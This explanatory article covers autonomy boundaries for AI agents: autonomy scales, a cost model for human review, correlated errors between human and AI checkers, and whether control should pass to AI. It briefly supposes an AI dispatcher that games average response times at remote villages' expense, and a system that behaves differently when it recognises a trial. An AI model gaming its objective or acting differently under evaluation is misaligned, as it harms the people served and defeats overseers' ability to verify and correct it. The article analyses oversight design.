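# Autonomy boundaries for AI systems: deciding where human oversight stays and when to revise it

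## What an autonomy boundary is

An autonomy boundary is a rule that states which actions an AI system may take alone, which need a person, and what would change that division. Companies, armed forces, regulators and AI laboratories all write such rules, though few of them use that name. The rules matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment system. An agent can act on its own bad answer immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

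The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that deploy agents, lists common features instead of defining the term: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it act. Both descriptions centre on action, which is what an autonomy boundary governs.

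A company might have an agent handle its supplier payments. The agent compares invoices with orders and holds credentials for the bank and the accounting system. It drafts payments, pays invoices, changes suppliers' bank details and closes suppliers' accounts. A clerk can fix a bad draft in a few minutes. If the agent pays the wrong invoice, the company has to ask for its money back. If it changes a supplier's bank details because of a forged letter, the change looks harmless until the next payment falls due, and from then on every payment goes to whoever sent the letter. Closing the wrong account leaves a supplier unpaid and perhaps unwilling to deliver. The agent uses the same credentials for all four actions, but a sensible company would treat them differently.

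### Autonomy and capability

A system's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how far the people responsible for it have set it up to act without a person's involvement. Suppose the company runs two payment systems. One uses a leading model that reads contracts, notices duplicate invoices and writes to suppliers in four languages, but a clerk has to approve every payment it prepares. The other is a crude program that compares invoice numbers with order numbers every night and pays whatever matches, with nobody watching. The crude program has much more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the similar example of an agent that runs continuously in the background of an application without supervision, though its only tool is a calculator.

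*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems that ExxonMobil has deployed but allows to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues judge it able to pursue an open-ended goal by itself, but a person approves its consequential steps because a badly run repair job can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil lets it only give advice because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well cannot be undone. Zheng and colleagues compare this arrangement to an employee who knows how to do a job but still has to ask first. The two cases show that an organisation can assess ability and permission separately and act on the difference, but they cannot show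 that such restraint is worthwhile, since the company picked them from its own business.

Usage data also suggest that ability alone does not determine how much autonomy a model is given. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if ability alone set autonomy, each new model should have produced a jump. Anthropic concluded that users were giving the models less latitude than they could handle. The company acknowledges that working time is a rough proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

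People also confuse autonomy with reach, which is what a system's tools and credentials allow it to touch. Feng and colleagues call this agency, and IMDA calls it action-space. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, plot reach against autonomy and divide reach into five steps, from reasoning over supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent with very broad reach may do nothing until an operator triggers each step, while one that can only read may run all day, scanning new legislation and posting summaries for staff. Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, money sent to a fraudster is no easier to recover if a clerk approved the payment.

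### Before, during or after the action

A human check is any point where a person can approve, change or stop what the system does. The person can approve an action before it happens, monitor the work with the power to intervene, or review it afterwards.

With prior approval, a payment waits until the clerk releases it. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to trigger the wait. A checkpoint stops the work at a predetermined step every time, while in an escalation the agent pauses because its confidence is low or the case is outside its scope. Escalation saves the clerk's time, but it depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong. If a forged letter asking for a change of bank details looked genuine, the agent would not pause, but a checkpoint on every such change would still put the letter in front of a person.

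A person who monitors lets the payments go out but can halt them. Experienced users of Claude Code move towards monitoring. Anthropic found that they switch off manual approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users, and interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring works only when the person can notice a problem and react before harm is done, so it suits a coding session better than a bank transfer that settles in seconds.

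Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, but reviewers can correct the damage where possible and change what the system does next. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, lets an agent close routine IT requests such as password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos accepts the delay because it can reverse every action in that group. If the payments company audited changed bank details every two weeks, it would mostly discover losses that had already happened.

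Assigning someone a role does not guarantee that they perform it well. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for automated cars, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. For AI agents, the catch rate measures how well a reviewer, human or automated, performs the role. It is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops. A company can estimate it with seeded errors, which are harmless test cases made to look like harmful actions, such as a fake request to change a supplier's bank details. Catch rates can fall because of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Drift is the loss of effective oversight without anyone having decided to end it.

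### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models. The usual starting point is a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators remotely control submersibles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The payments agent could collect and check invoices without human involvement, while a clerk still decides whether to pay.

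Cars made numbered levels of automation familiar to the public. SAE's scale runs from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5, and the human role changes sharply between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver has to monitor the surroundings constantly and be ready to take control. At level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a divided highway, and the driver has to respond when it requests help.

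Feng and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents and based their five levels on the user's role. Others quickly adopted these roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to grade risk, Safin and Balta adapt them for public administration, and IMDA condenses them into four degrees of human involvement.

| Level and user's role | What the user does and controls | The payments agent at that level |
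|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only when called on | The clerk decides what to pay and has the agent fill in the form |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit the agent's output or take over at any time | Clerk and agent split the day's invoices, and the clerk takes over a disputed one |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction; can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over | The agent plans the payment run and asks which suppliers should come first |
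| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles, supplies credentials and signs off consequential actions | The agent completes the run and requests a signature for large sums |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; holds only an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which in a system of several agents may be another agent. A payments agent at level 4 could therefore get every approval from another agent, so a boundary meant to keep a person involved has to specify that the user is a person.

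### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that capability alone doesn't determine it. They illustrate this with an agent that has the same model, tools and task at each level of autonomy. The model is comparable to OpenAI's early computer-using agent, and the agent can navigate screens, browse the web, run code and write documents on an ordinary computer. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 5, the agent plans the work, downloads and analyses the data, and delivers a finished report. Since the model and tools are the same at both levels, the difference must come from the role the developers gave the user.

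The demonstration establishes that developers can choose a lower level of autonomy than an agent's abilities would allow, but it gives less evidence about choosing a higher one. Zheng and colleagues first assess what the system can do, then select a permitted level no higher than that. This is a good rule, but nothing enforces it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people can give a weak model broad credentials. The crude overnight payment program is an example. Too much autonomy can therefore be dangerous in less advanced systems as well.

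Autonomy is harder to measure than to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and the alternative that Feng and colleagues propose does not fully separate autonomy from capability either. Their test begins with the agent working alone and adds human help round by round until the agent passes a chosen success threshold. The kind of help it needed determines its autonomy level. But an agent may fail the solo round because it lacks the ability or because its designers made it wait for an answer. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these causes, so the result depends on a careful reading of the logs of the user's actions.

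### What a single level hides

The same level number means different things on different scales, so a supplier who advertises "a level 3 agent" tells the buyer very little. In a car, level 3 means that the driver must respond to a request to take over. For Feng and colleagues, it means that the user advises. Zheng and colleagues use it for an agent that acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other safeguard. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it for an agent that carries out consequential actions by itself within set limits.

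A single agent may need several levels of autonomy on the same scale. SAE assigns levels to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so one car can operate at different levels during one trip. Similarly, Safin and Balta note that adding a checkpoint lowers autonomy at that step but leaves the rest of the work unchanged. The Dayos agent closes about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent, and may not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes, so no single level describes the whole agent. The payments agent can reasonably draft payments unsupervised while a person approves every change of bank details.

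An autonomy level also leaves out how long authority lasts. Zhu and Cai distinguish between what an agent may change, whether its credentials and obligations persist, and how directly its actions affect live systems. A payments agent with standing access to the bank can keep paying under last year's policy, to suppliers the company has since dropped, while an agent given permission for a single payment run can't continue after that run.

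The autonomy level is also a poor guide to how useful the human check is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval to do so. The second agent is classed as less autonomous, but if approval takes one easy click, the two carry similar risks.

### The parts of a complete boundary

A complete boundary specifies the class of action, the person's role, the owner of the rule, and the conditions for moving the boundary. The class has to be narrow enough that its members go wrong in similar ways, so "invoices that match an order, below a set sum, to unchanged bank details" is a better class than "payments". The role is whether the person approves, monitors or reviews. The owner is whoever may change the rule and answers for the result. Zheng and colleagues hold that no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation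 is prepared to be accountable for, but that test is of little use unless a particular person has to apply it.

A loosening condition is evidence, stated in advance, that would allow the company to reduce a human check. A tightening condition is an event or capability, also stated in advance, that would lead it to add or restore one. Written conditions are often the weakest part of a boundary. Dayos says it will reconsider some of its forbidden actions as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection improve and are shown to work in real use, but IMDA's account gives no numerical threshold for doing so. Feng and colleagues propose a firmer tightening condition. An outside body would issue certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy, and a certificate would lapse whenever the agent's tools, model or working environment changed. The developer would then have to apply for renewal.

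A complete rule for one class of the payments agent's actions might read as follows, with invented figures. The agent may pay an invoice of up to $1,000 without approval if it matches an order and the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days. A clerk approves every other payment. The finance director owns the rule. The limit may rise to $5,000 after 2,000 reviewed payments if none went to a wrong account. It falls to zero if the agent pays a forged invoice or the company replaces the underlying model, and stays there until the director has approved a new test.

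That is a conditional boundary, which may move when stated evidence arrives. A fixed boundary is meant to stay in place no matter how capable or reliable the system becomes. For example, the company might decide that an employee will always telephone the supplier before bank details change. A fixed boundary doesn't need a condition for loosening it, but its owner needs a reason for it that would still apply if the agent made fewer mistakes than the employee.

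## When a human check improves the result and when it only adds cost

A human check prevents some losses, blocks some good work by mistake and takes time. Its value, compared with letting the action go ahead unchecked, is

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate, and L is the loss if a harmful action goes through. Their product is the average loss the check prevents. In the second term, f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly blocks a good action, and M is the resulting loss. The last term, c, is the company's cost for the reviewer's time and the delay on every action.

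Suppose that 1 per cent of the payments agent's payments would go to the wrong account, at an average loss of $10,000, and that the clerk catches 60 per cent of them. The clerk then prevents $60 of loss per payment on average. If the clerk also holds up 2 per cent of good payments, at $100 each in late fees and lost goodwill, those delays cost about $2 per payment. Reviewing a payment costs $5, so the check saves about $53 per payment overall.

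Now the company installs a better model and the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent. The clerk prevents only $6 of loss per payment but still costs $7, so the check loses about $1 each time. With these figures, the check breaks even when roughly one payment in 860 is harmful.

| Illustrative case | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Loss (L) | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1% | 60% | $10,000 | about +$53 |
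| Better agent, same payments | 0.1% | 60% | $10,000 | about −$1 |
| Better agent, larger payments | 0.1% | 60% | $100,000 | about +$53 |
| Larger payments, less attentive clerk | 0.1% | 14% | $100,000 | about +$7 |

The third row shows what happens if the company responds to the lower error rate by trusting the agent with $100,000 payments. The stakes rise tenfold, which exactly cancels the improvement. In the fourth row, the clerk has spent months looking at 999 good payments for every bad one, and the catch rate has dropped to 14 per cent. The check still saves more than it costs, but restoring the old catch rate would be worth another $46 per payment. A lower error rate therefore isn't enough to decide whether to keep a check, because the stakes and the catch rate can also change, sometimes because the error rate fell.

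The company can calculate c from its payroll, but p and d are harder to know. It can estimate d by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Measured catch rates exist for some coding agents, but they are little help in predicting how many errors a clerk will catch when reviewing invoices. People may not even agree on which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

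The formula also treats payments as independent, which is often wrong for agents. Once a forged account number is in the supplier file, later payments match the file and look correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm from an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. With that link, the cheapest policy can be to review only some actions, whereas without it the cheapest is to review all or none. In one worked case, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions, even though the harm per action starts at only a third of the cost of a review. That share depends on an assumed rate of spread, so the general finding that partial review can be cheapest is more useful than the exact figure.

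### Approval as a bottleneck

The industry argument against routine approval is mostly about c. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents and warns that human approval, though a common security measure, is not always advisable. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) make an engineering argument in *Agent-Native Applications* that too much oversight reduces the efficiency gain and can make the reviews themselves worse. They would let routine work proceed inside a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application may do, which software enforces while the application runs. People would step in at specified checkpoints.

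The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If the payments agent prepares 500 payments a day and a clerk needs four minutes to review each, the reviews take 33 hours, more than four clerks can do in a working day. With fewer clerks, payments queue and the cost of delay grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and treats human attention as a budget, since every escalation nudges the reviewer towards approving without looking. Extra reviews can therefore both raise c and lower d, and dropping a nearly worthless check may improve the checks that remain.

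In *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) argues the opposite, that securing agents requires verifiable human authorisation. Both sides can be right about different actions. A high c is a good reason to drop human approval for $40 invoices from long-standing suppliers, but not for changes of bank details, where one mistake can misdirect months of payments.

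Making reviews faster also helps less than it seems to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of a computer-use agent. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large impact. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such an interface lowers c but leaves d unchanged, and a manager who goes by the reviewers' confidence will overestimate how well the check works.

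### The best alternative check

Comparing the clerk only with no check at all, as we have so far, overstates the clerk's value. Suppose the company can buy software that compares each account number with the bank's record of who holds the account. It costs ten cents a payment, stops half of the harmful payments and, like the clerk, wrongly blocks 2 per cent of good ones. With the original agent, the software is worth about $48 per payment. The clerk is worth about $53 compared with no check, but only about $5 more than the software.

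The company could also use both, with the clerk reviewing whatever the software lets through. If the two make their mistakes independently, the clerk catches 60 per cent of the remaining harmful payments and adds about $23 of value per payment. But the same convincing forgeries may fool both. In the worst case, a clerk who catches 60 per cent of all harmful payments catches only 20 per cent of those the software missed, and adds about $3 per payment.

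Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation for two checkers. If the first misses a share m₁ of harmful cases, the second misses m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁))·√(m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose one checker misses 10 per cent of cases and another misses 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.5 per cent of cases get past both. If the first checker also misses every case the second one misses, 5 per cent get past both. This tenfold difference can't be seen by looking at each checker's record separately.

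A common remedy is to have a model from another developer do the second check. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activations as well as their text. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, for example from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. The accuracy of the two checkers mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

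*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may be converging on the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

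A different reviewer can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

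Companies can partly measure shared error without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both checkers accept both sentences, they must have made the same mistake, because one of the sentences is false. Counting these cases gives only a minimum, because the test can't distinguish two checkers that both accept the false sentence and reject the true one from two that are right.

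People and models also fail on some of the same cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared intermediate physicians, senior physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases, and counted a group as correct when more than half of its answers were. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, the model and both groups got 16 cases right and 4 wrong. Only the model and the senior physicians solved another 7, and only the model solved the other 13. Neither group solved a case that the model missed. After seeing the model's answers, the senior group solved one such case. Individual physicians may have done better than their groups, and 40 cases are few, but a check by these physicians would have corrected very few of the model's mistakes, and the model would have been far more useful as a check on them.

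### People, AI and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

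The loss came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain (g = 0.19) that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it was significantly different from the result for decisions. Relative ability mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

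In one experiment, adding people to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and people with the AI reached 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, so this weakness directly affected the outcome.

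These experiments effectively measure V under special assumptions. Accuracy counts every mistake equally and leaves out time, so L equals M and c is zero. People using the hotel-review system lowered its accuracy by 4 points, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Under these assumptions, a reviewer helps only if d/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 99 times, which few reviewers could achieve.

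Approving payments is different because a payment to the wrong account costs far more than a delayed one, 100 times as much in the illustration. At a 1 per cent error rate, the reviewer then needs a ratio of only about 1 to 1, stopping about the same share of wrong payments as of correct ones, before counting the cost of time. A clerk could lower the share of payments handled correctly and still save the company a lot of money. The negative averages are therefore stronger evidence against having people remake an AI's decisions than against letting them stop a few dangerous ones.

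Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Excluding outliers shrinks it to −0.20. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

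AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, so the study itself depended on automated checks. An auditing agent from a different model family rechecked 30 papers and found no incorrect figures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons of AI alone with professionals who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The review gives median scores of 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little from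 a model that scored much higher than they did.

A more structured workflow narrowed the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Its lead over the two workflows was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

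In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues looked more closely at how the loss occurs. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for difficult written cases. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

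In 178 instances a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinician adopted the correct diagnosis in 85 of them and stayed wrong in the other 93. When the clinician was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, the clinician switched to a wrong answer in only one of 69 instances. If a hospital gave these clinicians a veto over GPT-5's diagnoses, f would be far higher than the 2 per cent in the payments example. M would also be high, because rejecting a correct diagnosis can leave the patient with a wrong one.

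How the two opinions are combined may matter as much as who gives them. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used a fixed formula instead of leaving the final decision to the clinician. For senior clinicians, the formula gave equal weight to the AI's probability and the clinician's stated confidence. The combined score was 98.1 per cent accurate on an external dataset, compared with 96.8 per cent for the senior clinicians alone. The AI alone averaged 97 per cent, but that figure covers several datasets, so the study does not show that the combination beats the AI on the same images. It does suggest that a clinician's judgement can add information even when the clinician is no more accurate than the AI.

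These results do not show that an AI system would do better alone in a hospital. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that written cases present curated information about a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmented and noisy. They also cite *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which covered 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Language models beat people in only 33 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now old, so the percentage is probably out of date, but the drop on more realistic tasks is a reason to distrust results from curated cases.

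*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. Its pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy came from two of these and was compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit. AI help improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36 per cent. A hospital that judged such documents by their overall quality could overlook a wrong dose or an omitted allergy.

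### What averages leave out

Average accuracy can hide the errors a company most wants a reviewer to catch. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 actions and makes 100 mistakes, of which 99 cost $100 each and one costs $1 million. A reviewer stops only the $1 million mistake and wrongly blocks 200 good actions, at $100 each. Accuracy falls from 99 to about 97 per cent, so the reviewer would look harmful in a study that measured only accuracy. But the company is about $930,000 better off after paying $5 for every review.

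Vaccaro and colleagues raised this problem in their 2024 analysis. They wrote that in radiology or bail decisions, including people may make sense even when AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very costly errors. They recommended performance measures that weight errors by their expected cost. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a stricter rule for financial documents, under which good results elsewhere cannot make up for errors in critical fields such as amounts. Lonkar has not tested the framework on real documents, but the rule fits the payments agent well, because reading every address correctly does not make up for sending money to the wrong account.

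Rare errors are also hard to observe. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, a trial of 500 actions has about a 95 per cent chance of containing none. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that demonstrations of agents can prove that a task is feasible while revealing little about the risk of extreme failures. Such trials also reveal little about whether a reviewer would catch a disastrous error. The argument for keeping a person to prevent disasters depends on the person catching them, and a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not carry over. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, some participants missed small errors with a large impact, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

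A company can solve part of the problem by setting a minimum standard and then minimising the cost of meeting it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy on new cases. They tried it on 16 agent systems that audited medical records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but to reach a target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's cases and only 29.6 per cent of the second's. Accuracy alone did not predict this difference, because the amount of review also depends on how well the policy can pick out the cases an agent got wrong.

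The method also allows a separate limit on severe losses, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases. This matters when a company could absorb a hundred losses of $10,000 but would not survive one loss of $1 million. V gives these equal weight because their totals are the same. With the limit, the company could rule out any policy that leaves too much risk of the $1 million loss, even if that policy is cheaper and has a higher average value. An organisation may also keep a person involved for reasons unrelated to outcomes, such as accountability, which V does not measure.

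## Whether people should step back once AI decides better

According to the value formula, a human check stops paying for itself once the system makes few enough mistakes. Some people in the AI industry go further and conclude that humans should give up whole areas of decision-making as AI overtakes them. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to others. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Amodei rejects the report's account of his position, but the argument needs an answer whoever holds it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

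1. In choosing who should decide, outcomes such as lives saved and human welfare matter most.
2. In some area, AI will demonstrably decide better than people.
3. Keeping people in charge of that area will then cost lives or welfare.
4. Control of that area should therefore pass to AI.

Proponents use driverless cars as an example. They say people should drive far less, or not at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If human drivers killed ten people a year in a town and driverless cars would kill two, eight more people would die each year because humans kept driving, including some pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

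Driving suits the argument unusually well, though. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a bad outcome, and crashes happen often enough to measure. The passenger still chooses the destination. If self-driving cars started hitting cyclists, a road authority could ban them within days, because most adults can still drive. An AI system that set taxes or ran a health service would share few of these features.

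The premise that human control will lead to more deaths is plausible where the gap in accuracy between people and AI is wide, as it was between the clinicians and GPT-5 in the nephrology trial. But it does not follow just from AI being better on average, because a less accurate person may still stop a rare disaster. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Better results and the right aims

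A system's average performance on tested cases is weak evidence of what it is aiming at. Suppose a national ambulance service lets an AI system decide which crew answers each call. In a year's trial, response times fall and more patients survive. But the system has learned to keep the average response time low, which is easiest if it serves nearby callers first and leaves remote villages waiting. Deaths still fall overall because most patients live in towns. The service would notice the problem only if somebody compared results by district, or if a flood caused most of the calls to come from villages.

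A system that can tell a trial from ordinary work may behave differently in the two, so even a long, clean trial record is weak evidence of its aims.

Defenders of a handover can answer that nobody verifies the aims of human dispatchers either. Some are careless or prejudiced, and the service judges them by their records. But a prejudiced dispatcher affects one shift in one control room, and colleagues with different faults work the others. A single AI system with a mistaken aim would apply it in every control room in the country at once.

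A more careful version of the argument requires the AI to have the right aims. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's critical essay *Handing over humanity* (2026), would let a "godlike AI" choose its own direction and humanity's. He would do so only after people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that its aims match theirs. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine this. Alexander's condition answers the objection about aims, but showing that it is met would take far more evidence than a count of crashes.

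For some decisions, no test could show that AI decides better, because people disagree about what a better decision is. Two economists with identical forecasts may disagree about how much growth to give up for a more equal distribution of income. An AI system could predict the effects of a tax more accurately than either of them, but whether it decided better would depend on whose priorities it used. More broadly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence offers the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

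### The power to reverse a handover

A handover that people can reverse is a much smaller gamble than a permanent one. In the ambulance example, let q be the chance that the system has a wrong aim. With the right aim it saves b lives a year compared with human dispatchers, and with a wrong one it costs w lives a year. N is the number of years under consideration, and T is how many of those years a wrong aim lasts before people take back control. The expected number of lives saved is

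(1 − q)·b·N − q·w·T

Suppose the right aim saves 10 lives a year, a wrong aim loses 50, and the chance of a wrong aim is one in five. Over 30 years, the handover saves 220 lives on average if dispatchers would take over again after two years of a wrong aim. If they could never take over again, it loses 60 lives on average, even though the system and its trial record are the same. Each extra year that a wrong aim lasts reduces the average number of lives saved by 10, so the handover loses more lives than it saves on average if a wrong aim would last more than 24 years.

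This is a reason to keep T short, which the service can do while still handing over the work. It could keep some trained dispatchers and a working control room even while the system outperforms them. A manager who looks only at average performance will see this as waste, because the dispatchers have nothing to do in a good year.

The power to reverse does little good, however, if nobody can recognise a wrong aim. T is then 30 years even with a full staff of dispatchers on standby. A system far better at dispatching will also sometimes make correct choices that look wrong, and its supervisors may overrule them, just as the clinicians in that trial often rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses. People who want to keep control therefore need ways to judge a system without understanding each choice, such as counting deaths by district.

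Refusing a better system also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a machine's mistake. With the same figures, delaying a reversible handover by one year lowers the expected total from 220 lives to 212. Delay can still be the better choice if engineers use the time well. If they cut the chance of a wrong aim from 20 to 15 per cent, the total rises to about 232.

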